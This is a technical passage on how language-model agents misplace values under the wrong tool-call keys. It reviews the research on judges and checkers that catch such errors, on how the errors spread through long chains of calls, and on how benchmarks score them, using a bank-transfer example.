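3. The context must support only one reasonable action. The model that checks this doesn't see the proposed call, so it can't simply find reasons to approve it.

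The second stage uses the relation DerivedFrom(p, v, e), which holds if the value v for parameter p follows from the evidence e. The value needn't appear word for word in the evidence. For example, $1,700 follows from a statement that the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. The stage skips values that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.

Because the relation includes the parameter, it can catch a value from the request that is placed under the wrong key. The request "Move $200 from savings to checking" contains "checking" but gives no evidence that the money should leave that account, so DerivedFrom(`from_account`, "checking", e) is false. The third stage should stop the request "Move $200 between my accounts" because a transfer in either direction would fit it.

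She and colleagues tested the system with 11 language models on two sets of recorded agent runs. They compared it with a single prompt that asks a model whether a call is misaligned, meaning it departs from what the user intended. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

| Recorded runs | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 148 misaligned runs, Agent-SafetyBench: missed | 44.3% | 2.1% |
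| 62 misaligned runs, WorkBench: missed | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| 34 aligned runs, Agent-SafetyBench: stopped | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 326 successful runs, WorkBench: stopped | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The 2.1% has limited relevance to wrong keys because most of the requests in Agent-SafetyBench were missing information. WorkBench is more relevant because its misaligned runs include wrong tools and wrong arguments, though the results don't show how many values were under the wrong key. The system's miss rate on WorkBench depended heavily on the model, ranging from 0.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

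The 14.5% is an actual false-alarm rate, but it comes from only 34 runs. The researchers warn that this is too few to conclude that ProvenanceGuard causes no more false alarms than the single prompt. The 13.0% may include some justified stops, because a run can match WorkBench's expected actions even if the request was too vague to act on.

If wrong keys are rare, rates like these could make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tasks contain a wrong key and the system performs as it did on WorkBench. It would stop about 81 of the bad tasks and 1,287 of the good ones, so only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. Each check also cost about one cent on average across four commercial models and took 2.9 seconds with the fastest reported set-up. That is reasonable for a payment but slow for an agent that makes hundreds of small changes.

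ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's own plan. If the agent correctly plans to move money out of savings but then swaps the accounts in the call, the call conflicts with both the plan and the request. If the agent misread the request when planning, the call will match the plan, and the system may let it through.

### A checker that favours familiar values

A misplaced value usually appears somewhere in the conversation, and language models that check arguments tend to trust values that appear there. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, showed this by hiding the source of a correct value from four judge models while leaving a wrong value visible. The judges scored the visible wrong value higher than the correct one more than half the time. The three judges that could read the full history recovered almost completely when they received it.

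In another test, the researchers took 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the history and showed the judges the passages that contained them. The average score rose by 14 to 39 points out of 100 for every judge. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of the wrong values, while the largest, Qwen3.8 27B, accepted only two. Quoting the passage that contains a value can make a weaker judge more confident in a mistake.

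Ma and colleagues' remedy, DeRef, has a separate model read the full history without seeing the proposed call and write down the value each argument should have and where that value comes from. The judge then compares the call with these notes. For the transfer, the notes would list "savings" for `from_account`, so the exchanged call would not match them.

The researchers measured how often each judge scored a right value above a wrong one, where chance is 50%. DeRef raised this rate for all four judges on all three benchmarks, by 1.4 to 22.1 points. In every case, it also did better than passages selected the way ProvenanceGuard selects them. But the notes have to be right, because many judges changed their verdicts to match when the researchers replaced the correct value in the notes with a wrong one. A second model that misunderstands the key `payer` in the same way as the first would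 approve the same mistake.

### Asking the user to confirm

When ProvenanceGuard blocks a call, the harness can ask the user to confirm or clarify it. An agent can also ask when no call has been blocked. In a shopping transcript in *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), an agent lists the earbuds the customer will return, the replacement, the $32.48 refund and the gift card it will go to, then asks the customer to reply yes.

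As with the transfer, the agent could describe this return correctly and still write the wrong call. A safer harness would hold the finished call, have ordinary code turn it into a sentence for the user, and run exactly that call if the user agreed. If the model rewrote the call after the confirmation, it could swap the values then.

The tool's developer should base that sentence on what the software does with each key. "Checking will fall from $450 to $250" is harder to misread than `from_account: checking`, and it stays correct even if the key's description is wrong. Names also work better than identifiers. A customer probably can't tell that two ten-digit account numbers are swapped, but would notice "Dana will pay you $40" when they owe Dana the money.

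People don't always read such messages carefully. Earlier in the shopping transcript, the customer answered "yes" when the agent needed them to choose among several replacements. Developers therefore have to save confirmations for calls that are worth the interruption. If 1 call in 1,000 has a wrong key, the expected loss per call is three cents when the error would cause a $30 overdraft fee, but $20 when it would cause an unrecoverable $20,000 payment. Ma and colleagues recommend sending high-stakes calls to a person, or to a check that doesn't rely on a judge.

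Confirmation is less practical for extraction. A company that processes 10,000 invoices overnight has nobody waiting to approve each one, and a clerk would have to open the original to see that two prices were swapped. For errors that checking the totals can't reveal, the company could have someone compare a random sample with the originals to at least estimate the error rate.

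## How a misplaced value affects later calls

If no check catches a transfer with its accounts exchanged, the agent carries on with the task. Suppose the customer has $5,000 in savings and $900 in checking, and types "Move $200 from savings to checking, then pay my $1,000 rent from checking." The agent exchanges the two accounts in its first call, which leaves $700 in checking instead of $1,100. Its second call correctly requests a $1,000 payment from checking, but the account doesn't have enough money to cover it.

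| | Correct transfer | Exchanged transfer, bank refuses the rent | Exchanged transfer, bank allows an overdraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking after the transfer | $1,100 | $700 | $700 |
| Checking after the rent call | $100 | $700 | -$300 |
| Savings at the end | $4,800 | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Landlord receives the rent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Error message to the agent | None | Insufficient funds | None |

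An error is loud if it returns an error message to the agent and silent if it doesn't. The exchanged transfer is silent in both endings. When the bank refuses the rent payment, the error message is about that payment, which is correct, and not about the transfer. The agent might retry the payment and fail again, or tell the customer that they can't afford the rent even though there is $5,200 in savings.

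The agent might also move the missing $300 from savings to checking and pay the rent. Checking would then hold $0 instead of $100, and the agent could report success without discovering its mistake. A full repair would move $400 from savings to checking, $200 to reverse the wrong transfer and $200 to make the right one.

If the bank allows the overdraft, the agent receives two success messages, and the customer may first learn of the problem when charged a $30 fee. The bank could make this less likely by returning the new balances after each transfer. An agent that reads "checking: $700" instead of just "transfer complete" has a chance to stop before it pays $1,000.

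### The chance that a chain has no errors

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to misplace a value. In the simplest model, each of n calls contains a wrong-key error with probability e, whatever happened in the other calls. Then:

P(no errors in the chain) = (1 - e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per call, a chain of 20 calls has an 82% chance of containing no errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at this rate the chance falls below one half at 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would raise the chance for 20 calls to 98%.

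The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose one tool in 100 has confusing keys, and a model always swaps the values for that tool and never for the others. An agent that picks a tool at random and calls it 20 times will make either no errors or 20. The average error rate is still 1%, but 99% of the chains have no errors.

According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), if the errors of agents in a chain are positively associated, the chance that none of them fails is at least the product of their individual chances of success. Several calls may share a cause of error, since *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* found that failure rates varied with what was wrong in the documentation, the request or the tool results.

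In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the independence assumption on 19 models. Their tasks use simulated web services, where an agent might have to renew an expired login and then fetch a sensor reading. They measured how often each model completed each subtask alone, multiplied those rates to predict its success on chains of the same subtasks, and compared the prediction with the actual result. Predicted and actual success were both about 84% for chains of two, but for chains of 20 the models succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with a predicted 41.4%.

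Part of that gap comes from the grading, which checks only a chain's last subtask and the earlier results it depends on, so a model can get an intermediate step wrong and still pass. The researchers also think that a model that does well on the early parts of a simulated world tends to do well on the later parts, but they don't separate the two effects. The 74.4% also excludes two of the eleven full-length worlds, in which no model passed the longest chain. With those included, success was 60.9%.

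An error can also make later errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites the coding agent SWE-agent, whose edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of this drop might be due to difficult files, which would cause both the first failure and the later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports more direct evidence that the errors themselves contribute to later ones. In its experiment, models stayed accurate for longer when they could see only their most recent turns, and so fewer of their own past mistakes. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier research found that letting a model reason before it answers removes this effect.

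This second kind of dependence doesn't change the chance of a clean chain, as long as e is the error rate of calls with no errors before them. It only adds errors to chains that already have one. But a developer who measures e across all calls will include these knock-on errors, and the formula will predict too few clean chains.

Finally, a chain with an error can still end well. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, and a share h of the rest do no harm, the rate of harmful errors falls to e × (1 - r) × (1 - h). For example, if checking had started with $1,500, the exchanged transfer would leave $1,300 and might not affect the rent payment. The $200 would still be in the wrong account, though, so whether the error was harmless depends on what the customer planned to do with that money.

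### How much damage one wrong value does

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) contains the closest test of a silent wrong argument. Software intercepted the first tool call of a task and replaced one value with another that fit the schema, such as Manchester instead of London or a date 180 days off. The agent received the result of the altered call and continued. Gurram compared each run with an unaltered run of the same task and model.

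Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the failure rate rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. This understates the damage, because in many runs the model called no tool, so there was nothing to alter. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation, the failure rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Of the 277 tasks in this group that the models completed correctly without the change, 186 failed with it.

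Few agents recovered by noticing the odd result and repeating the call. Of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong across all the pairs, 157 failed because the agent never made the call again with the correct value. Current agents may well do better, because the models were older, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-mini, and the prompt gave them the tools' names and descriptions without the schemas. The replacement values came from outside the request, so these weren't wrong-key errors, but an agent that searches for flights from Paris to New York instead of New York to Paris is in much the same position as one that receives the weather for Manchester.

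Since 186 of the 277 tasks failed, the formula can be roughly corrected by assuming that two thirds of wrong values do harm. A 1% error rate then becomes a harmful error rate of about 0.67%, and 87% of 20-call chains avoid harm instead of 82%. This correction treats an error in any call like an error in the first, although a later error has fewer calls left to affect.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, compared wrong values with other mistakes. They took successful runs from nine models, cut them off partway, added one faulty call and its result, and had a model finish the task. The table shows the average drop in task completion rate, in percentage points, calculated from their per-model results.

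| Faulty call | Three proprietary models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 2 | 7 |
| No parameters filled in | 3 | 8 |
| Wrong parameter name | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong parameter value | 4 | 16 |

In their summary, the researchers say that parameter errors cut success by over 12% in most cases, while wrong tools cut it by less than 8%. But in their own figures, success fell by more than 12 percentage points in only 8 of the 27 results for parameter errors, and by more than 8 points in 2 of the 9 results for wrong tools. Parameter errors still did more harm than wrong tools, which makes sense. An agent that has called an irrelevant tool can often see that the result is useless and choose another tool, whereas a wrong value produces a result that looks like an answer. The researchers describe the agents as blindly trusting that result.

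Model size helped with some of these errors but not others. After a call with no parameters, performance fell by 5.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and by 0.2 points for the 72-billion-parameter version. After a call with a wrong value, it fell by 13.6 and 13.0 points, respectively. The test used invented keys as wrong names and random changes as wrong values, so it did not measure exchanges directly. An exchange should behave more like a wrong value, since both can produce a plausible result.

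Newer models are still vulnerable. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on shopping and live-video tasks from a company's real workflows. Each model took over a task partway through, with three versions of the history. The first was correct. The second contained a plausible wrong value, such as a profile that gave "blockchain" as the interest of a user who mostly watches local football. The third had an explicit failure in place of the value.

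Success rates were 72% to 83% with the correct value, 51% to 56% with the explicit failure, and 28% to 40% with the silent error. The agents could have recovered in every case, because calling the original tool again returned the right value, but they noticed the silent error in only 21% to 34% of runs. Even when they noticed it and called the tool again, about a third of those runs failed, sometimes because the agent overrode the right value with a rule of its own.

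Errors near the start did the most damage. Agents succeeded in 31% of tasks with an early silent error and in 40% with a late one, although they noticed the early errors more often. In *RITE*, a language model judged that 21 of the 167 wrong values would have left the business outcome unchanged, for example because average viewing times of 64 and 77 seconds both pass a 60-second threshold. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to matter, so the harmless share could be higher in ordinary work.

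### Keeping track of values across calls

In these experiments the researchers supplied the error, whereas FuncBenchGen, the test generator in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, shows what happens when models make their own. It creates functions with meaningless names, such as `func_yep`, each of which takes some numbers and returns another. To get the number the user asked for, the model has to work out which function's output belongs in which function's input. If any input is wrong, the function returns a random number with no error message, so one misplaced value can make every later result that depends on it wrong.

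GPT-5 found the right answer in 72.5% of tasks that needed 5 functions, 38.2% of those that needed 10, and 15.0% of those that needed 20. If each group of 5 calls succeeded independently 72.5% of the time, the last two figures would be 53% and 28%. The simple formula overestimates success here, whereas it greatly underestimated success in APIFlow-Bench. Longer tasks have more values to confuse as well as more calls, so the error rate per call probably rises with length. APIFlow-Bench also gives agents truthful error messages with hints, which makes repair much easier.

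The executor recorded why each faulty call failed. Of GPT-5's errors, 79.6% involved a value it had not yet obtained, and 20.4% involved a wrong value for something it had already obtained. GPT-5 never called a function that didn't exist or gave the wrong number of inputs. In one failed run, it obtained the correct number in its fifth call but used the output of an irrelevant function instead in its ninth. That is close to a wrong-key error, and a type check wouldn't catch it because both values are integers.

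The researchers then had every function return its own output plus a list of all the values found so far. This gave the model no new information, but it raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3% on tasks with 5 necessary functions. It made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. A bank could do the same by adding the current balance of each account to every result. The list helps the model keep track of the values it has, but it would also repeat any wrong values without marking them as doubtful.

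### What agents do with error messages

An agent can respond to an explicit error more easily than to a silent one, but it still has to notice the error and choose the right response. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents noticed faults in 1,920 runs of multi-step tasks with six models, where software introduced at most one fault per run. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases when the tool returned an explicit error and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs without a fault, so part of the 58.8% is probably coincidence. Telling the agents to check each result didn't help.

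The exchanged transfer might be even harder to notice, because the bank's report of $700 in checking is correct, unlike the false value returned in Kraishan's test. The agent has to realise that the customer's request should have produced a different balance.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied the next step, when the agent has an error message and must decide whether to retry the call, change it, or stop and tell the user. They tested 13 open models and varied how the message reached the model:

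- They left the error in the tool's result, as most harnesses do.
- They added a sentence of guidance there, for example that the failure was temporary and a retry should work.
- They deleted the failed call from the conversation and put a note with the error and the guidance in a user message.
- They kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it.

In the first arrangement, five of six models retried after at most 37% of temporary failures, although retrying was the right response. Guidance and a more prominent position each helped most models. But deleting the failed call could keep a model from giving up when it should. With the error left in the tool's result, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of errors it couldn't fix. That fell to 2% when the researchers deleted the call, and rose to 100% when they kept the call and added the note after it.

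On ToolMaze, a public benchmark, the last arrangement raised success on tasks with explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. The software had to infer the type of each error from its wording, and it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of the explicit errors in ToolMaze. A version given the correct type of every error did 17 to 19 points better.

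In the rent example, "insufficient funds" would probably count as an error the agent can't fix by retrying, so good guidance would tell it to stop and inform the customer. That is a fairly good outcome, because the customer may then look at the balances. But guidance based on the message's wording can't show that an earlier call caused the error. The bank could help by including recent activity in the message: "Checking holds $700 after a $200 transfer to savings." Bad guidance could also do harm, for example by telling the agent to retry a payment. Woo and colleagues warn that a retry can duplicate the payment, since a request that timed out may have gone through.

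### Errors that the model did not make

A transfer in the wrong direction doesn't prove that the model wrote the wrong call, because software between the model and the function can change the call's contents. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens to shell calls, in which an agent writes a command for the operating system. They treated the model's call as the intent, whatever the user wanted, and compared it with what each program along the way received. For example, a model might write `console.log("test")` and the program might receive `console.log(test)`, in which `test` is a variable name instead of text.

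The main data are 47,828 calls that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex made on Windows computers at one company. The researchers picked the calls that were long or contained quotation marks, backslashes or other text at risk of alteration, then replayed them without executing them.

| Calls | Changed on the way | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All shell calls | 1,199 of 47,828 | 2.5% |
| Calls with text at risk | 1,199 of 11,982 | 10.0% |
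| At risk, Claude Code's Bash tool | 902 of 7,491 | 12.0% |
| At risk, PowerShell | 297 of 4,491 | 6.6% |

Some types of change gave the agent no warning. When the harness merged pairs of backslashes, 535 of 663 altered calls (80.7%) ran the wrong action with no error message, but when it cut a long command short, the call always failed with an error. Whether calls were changed at all also depended heavily on the set-up. On Linux, four harnesses that pass the command directly to the shell changed none of 1,779 calls.

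The error messages misled the agents because they referred to text that the agents had written correctly. Of 426 calls that failed with a parsing error, the researchers traced 306 to the software between the agents and their tools. The agents recovered from 162 of those 306 failures by retrying, gave up on 30 after retrying, and didn't retry the other 114.

Automated judges made the same mistake. Two people independently examined a sample of loud failures, and the researchers used the 102 on which they agreed. The software in between had caused 56 of them. One method, in which a language model reads the whole record of a run and names the cause, blamed the agent's model for 97 of the 102 and identified none of the 56. Two other methods found 29 and 25 of the 56, but each also wrongly blamed the software for 20 of the other 46 failures. The judges do poorly because the record contains the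 call and its result, but not what the program received. The researchers chose the sample to include different kinds of failure, so 56 in 102 isn't an estimate of how often software is to blame.

There is much less evidence for structured tools, which receive their arguments as JSON. Yang and colleagues sent 20 test values with quotation marks, backslashes, line breaks and other special characters to four servers that use the Model Context Protocol. One server changed a value on Windows, and one did on Linux. The researchers also describe a server that turned a backslash in a web address into a forward slash, and a file server on Windows that wrote to a hidden part of the file `a` when asked to write to `a:b`. The servers reported success each time. None of these changes moved a value from one key to another, and plain words like "savings" contain nothing that such software is likely to alter.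 If a transfer goes the wrong way, the model is therefore still the more likely cause.

Software around the model can also cause faulty tool calls. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes adapters, pieces of code that fill in defaults and rewrite arguments before a tool runs. If an adapter changes what a call's parameters mean, the call can perform the wrong operation even though it matches the schema. The servers that run the model can introduce errors even earlier. *FailureAtlas* (2026) includes cases in which these servers merged the arguments of separate tool calls into malformed JSON and reported no error.

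If the bank's tool passed its values by position to an older function that expects the receiving account first, the money would leave checking even if the model's call was correct. To tell this apart from a wrong-key error, the developer needs to log both the call that the model wrote and the values that the function received. If the call has "savings" under `from_account` but the function received "checking" as the paying account, the fault is in the bank's code, and retraining the model won't fix it.

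## How evaluators score a wrong key

Developers compare two models, or two versions of a tool, by running them on test requests and scoring the calls. Evaluators commonly compare each call with a reference call, give partial credit for each correct field, check the final state of a simulated database, or ask a language model to judge. For the request "Move $200 from savings to checking", a call that swaps the two accounts can score anywhere from zero to full marks, depending on the method.

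### Comparison with a reference call

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes its leaderboard as the de facto standard for evaluating tool calls. The leaderboard's main method converts the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name, keys and values and ignores details such as spacing. A program then compares the tree with the reference without having to run the function, so the method works for thousands of functions.

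*UniACE* (2026) restates the rules of the leaderboard's fourth and current version, and *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) explains how the tree comparison handles types. Together they give this procedure:

1. The function's name must match the reference exactly, including capital letters.
2. The keys must match exactly.
3. The values must have the right types and match those in the reference. Lists must have their items in the same order.
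4. If a request needs several calls, the model may write them in any order, but the number of calls must match, and one wrong call fails the whole request.

The transfer with two values exchanged has the right name, keys and types, but those values differ from the reference, so it scores zero. A call to the wrong tool or a transfer of the wrong amount, such as $250, would also score zero.

In some of the tests, the evaluator runs the function and compares the results. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, which adapts part of the leaderboard to another testing framework, includes an example with a loaded die that lands on six 60% of the time. The user wants the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls, and the reference is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. Both `n` and `k` are integers, so a model could swap them and still satisfy the schema. The function would calculate the chance of 20 sixes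 in five rolls, which is zero, while the right answer is about 0.13%. Comparing results catches this swap, but it would miss one between `quantity` and `unit_price` if the function returned only the order's total.

Wrong keys have little effect on a model's overall score. According to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, agentic tasks such as web search make up 40% of the score and multi-turn conversations 30%. Two groups of single-turn calls and a group of hallucination tests make up 10% each. A model that swapped two values in 5% of its single-turn calls would lose one point out of 100. The summary files described in Gorilla's guide, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, break scores down by test category, so a reader couldn't tell from them whether the model lost that point by swapping values or by misreading them.

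### Partial credit for each field

A score of zero treats a call with one wrong value as harshly as a call with ten. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, give partial credit instead. They had 22 open models turn 995 synthetic emails, such as sick-leave and equipment-loan requests, into JSON objects, and scored the fields with this formula:

field score = 0.25 × F1(keys) + 0.75 × F1(values)

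F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the output contains wrong entries or lacks right ones. The transfer with the accounts exchanged has all three keys but only one right value, so without credit for similar strings it scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.5. A transfer with the right amount and no accounts would also score 0.5 by the usual F1 formula. The bank's software would reject that call but would carry out the one with the accounts exchanged.

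Tenckhoff and colleagues then average the field score with a measure of document success:

document success = (correct outputs ÷ tests) × (1 - failed outputs ÷ tests)

A failed output is one that is empty, unreadable or seriously in breach of the schema. To choose the best way of prompting each model, they used a separate tally. It adds 10 points for a perfect output and takes off 1 for each deviating value or extra key, 2 for each missing value or key, and 15 for a failed output. Here is how three sets of 100 transfers would score, again without credit for similar strings:

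| Faults in 100 transfers | Field score | Document success | Average of the two | Prompt tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with the accounts exchanged | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.925 | 880 |
| 10 unreadable | 0.947 | 0.810 | 0.879 | 750 |
| 20 with the accounts exchanged | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 760 |

Both scores rate ten exchanges above ten unreadable outputs, and the tally rates even 20 exchanges above ten unreadable outputs. For a bank, this ranking is backwards. The harness can detect an unreadable call and ask the model to try again, but an exchange moves the customer's money. If a retry costs one cent and an exchange causes a $30 overdraft fee, one exchange costs as much as 3,000 unreadable calls.

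The weights make more sense for the benchmark's own task. Tenckhoff and colleagues point out that many systems accept only fully valid JSON, and a company that processes emails overnight may have nobody to deal with failures. They chose the field weights partly on feedback from practitioners. They favour values because a wrong value can silently corrupt whatever uses the output, while a missing or extra key is often less severe. But they deduct more for a missing value than for a wrong one, which is hard to reconcile with that reason.

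The weights matter because the researchers found that a good choice of prompt helped smaller models produce valid structure but increased the number of errors in content. A tally that penalises failed outputs heavily will tend to favour such a prompt. Developers who know roughly how much harm each kind of error does could set the weights in proportion.

Partial credit for similar strings can also reward serious errors. Tenckhoff and colleagues give a wrong string credit in proportion to its similarity to the right one, measured by the number of single-character edits between them, though they penalise drastically different strings. Turning "savings" into "checking" takes six edits, and the longer word has eight letters, so the two are 25% similar under a simple version of this measure. The account numbers `acc_0000012345` and `acc_0000012346` are 93% similar. A model that swapped them in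 a transfer would send the money in the wrong direction and still get nearly full credit. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of tool calls in conversations, also uses soft scoring for string values. Soft scoring is reasonable for a message or a search phrase, but identifiers and account names should have to match exactly.

A developer can also report partial and strict scores side by side. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, measured field accuracy (the share of fields that are right) and output accuracy (the share of outputs with every field right). On a task to extract personal information in up to 56 categories, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of outputs. An exchange in an otherwise correct output makes two fields wrong, so the whole output counts as wrong. If the output has 56 fields, its field accuracy is still 96%, which makes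 the error look minor even if the two fields are the buyer's and the seller's names.

### Comparison of the final state

An agent may be able to complete a longer task with several different sequences of calls, so requiring it to match a single reference sequence would be too strict. An evaluator can instead give the agent a simulated database and check what the database contains afterwards. According to EvalScope's *bfcl v3*, the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tests check the state after each turn. tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service, compares the database with a goal state at the end of the conversation.

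If the customer starts with $5,000 in savings and $900 in checking, the correct $200 transfer leaves $4,800 and $1,100. The exchanged transfer leaves $5,200 and $700, so it fails. Each account is off by $400, twice the amount of the transfer, whereas a missing transfer would leave each account off by $200. An evaluator who saves the final balances could search for this pattern as a clue that the accounts were exchanged.

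An agent that noticed its mistake and moved $400 back would end with the right balances and pass. That seems fair, provided that nothing happened between the mistake and the repair. If the agent makes the repair only after the customer complains, a check at the end of each turn would record the original error, but a check at the end of the conversation would not.

Two exchanges can also cancel each other. Suppose the customer wants $200 moved into checking on Monday and back into savings on Friday. If the agent exchanges the accounts both times, the balances will be right at the end of the week, but checking will have held $700 instead of $1,100 in between. An $800 bill on Wednesday would have overdrawn the account.

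Comparing database states can't detect errors that leave the database unchanged. If an agent searches for flights from Paris to New York instead of New York to Paris, the search doesn't change the database. The evaluator also needs to compare the agent's calls or its final answer, at least for tools that only look things up.

### Judgement by a language model

A judge's task depends on what the evaluator gives it. The judge in *UniACE* receives the reference call and the Berkeley rules, finds the model's calls in a record of the run, and returns a score of 0 or 1 with its reasoning. To catch the exchanged transfer, it only has to detect that two strings differ. An ordinary program, given both calls, could do this with less compute.

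*SynAE* (2026), which measures the quality of synthetic test data, gives its judge the user's request and the expected call. The prompt asks whether the call does what the conversation requires and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer, with "no" for a partly correct call. For a money transfer, the judge therefore has to work out which way the money should go.

Whether a judge catches a wrong key also depends on what it is asked to find. In *CONFETTI*, GPT-4o-mini reads the conversation, the call and the schemas, and lists any hallucinated parameters. In the transfer with the swapped account names, both names come from the customer, so a judge could reasonably list neither as hallucinated.

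Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the swapped columns and rows in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*. The researchers had also planted other errors in the table, and had told the model to compare it carefully with the sources.

| Planted error | Found |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 0 of 7 |
| Cells in the wrong column or row | 0 of 40 |
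| Random sentence inserted | 1 of 4 |

The model did poorly on every kind of error, so the test doesn't show that misplaced values are especially hard to find. It was also a small trial in late 2024 with one model, which had to check five documents at a time against long instructions. Current models may do much better, though the 2026 tests of ProvenanceGuard and DeRef, described earlier, found similar weaknesses in judges of tool calls.

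A developer can measure how well a judge detects wrong keys before relying on it. Starting with calls known to be correct, a program exchanges two values of the same type in half of them. The judge's verdicts then give its miss rate m on the altered calls and its false-alarm rate f on the others. If the judge later flags a share o of a model's calls, the model's error rate e is roughly:

e = (o - f) ÷ (1 - m - f)

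For example, if a judge misses 30% of exchanges, raises false alarms on 2% of correct calls and flags 6% of a model's calls, the estimated error rate is about 5.9%. The estimate assumes that the judge finds real exchanges as easily as planted ones, and that the calls contain no other kinds of error. With a judge like the one in the scoping-review test, m would be 100% and the formula would be useless.

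### Correct calls that lose marks

Strict scoring also fails some calls that would have done what the user wanted. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026), in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, trained a very small model (270 million parameters) to operate an Android phone. It chose the right function in all 965 tests but exactly matched the reference in only 76.5% of them. It failed all 42 tests that began with a phone call and all 29 that began with an email. The researchers attribute these failures to two true-or-false settings, `dial_call` and `create_chooser`, which the references include and the model leaves out.

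They then rescored the calls by whether each one would run correctly. The function names still had to match, and every required argument had to be present and correct. The model could leave out the two settings, though, because the phone's software sets them to false. It could also add or drop any other optional argument in the schema. The model's score rose to 100%.

This second score is probably too generous. `dial_call` determines whether the phone opens the dial pad or places the call, and some references set it to true, so leaving it out can change what the phone does. The text of an SMS is optional in these tools, so the rule would accept a message with no text. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee expected that filling in default settings would raise accuracy to only about 84%. Much of the rest of the increase presumably comes from the looser rule for other optional arguments.

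That rule would also hide some wrong keys. In the monthly transfer described earlier, the model moved a date from `start_date` to `end_date`, both of which are optional. It dropped one optional argument and added another, so its call would pass. A call that swapped `from_account` and `to_account` would still fail, because both are required. An evaluator who wants to forgive omissions should list the keys and values that are safe to leave out.

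Exact comparison also rejects equivalent values. The phone model sometimes wrote `14165550104` where the reference had `+14165550104`. Converting both numbers to a standard form before comparing them would fix this. The Berkeley rule that list items must be in the same order could also reject equivalent lists, such as the same email recipients in a different order.

Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. Writing for Cleanlab, whose software detects faulty annotations, Goh and Mueller found incorrect or inconsistent reference answers in every public structured-output benchmark they examined. They published examples and their own corrected benchmarks but no error rates, so it is hard to say how much the faults changed any model's score.

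A few wrong reference answers can badly distort an estimate of a rare error. Suppose 2% of the reference answers for a set of lease contracts swap the landlord and the tenant, and a model swaps them 1% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the evaluator will report an error rate of about 3%, and two thirds of the reported errors will be correct outputs. Someone should therefore check the source document before counting an apparent swap as a model error.

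Other references require something the user never said. One test request in *RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) is "Hi, I need a new password. Can you generate a random one for me?" The reference specifies a length of 12. Exact comparison would mark a model wrong for choosing 16, although the user would probably be just as happy with it.

### What a score has to report

Garimella and colleagues try to make scores more informative by checking each call in stages and recording the first one it fails:

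1. **Registry conformance:** the function is in the list of tools that the model received.
2. **Structural completeness:** the call has all the required keys and no keys from outside the schema.
3. **Argument grounding:** the request supports the values. Strings and numbers have to appear in its text, except that the check skips a number if the request contains none.

The third stage would accept a 16-character password, because the request doesn't mention a number. The checks don't use a reference call, and a separate score compares the call with the reference.

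The stages help a developer decide what to fix. Garimella and colleagues tested six small models on requests from three sources and let them retry up to 15 times, telling them only "No" after each failure. On the Berkeley requests, 99.0% of the models' calls then named a real tool, and the weakest stage was argument grounding, at 65.5%. On requests from another source, the weakest stage was structural completeness, at 70.6%. Constrained decoding might help with structural completeness but would do little for argument grounding.

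However, the exchanged transfer passes all three stages. `transfer` is a real tool, the call has the right keys, and "savings", "checking" and 200 all appear in the request. The third stage checks that each value appears in the request, but not that the call puts it under the right key. The table compares the scores for four versions of the transfer, with the same starting balances as before.

| Call | Exact match | Fields right | Final balances (savings, checking) | First failed stage |
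|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 3 of 3 | $4,800, $1,100 | None |
| Accounts exchanged | 0 | 1 of 3 | $5,200, $700 | None |
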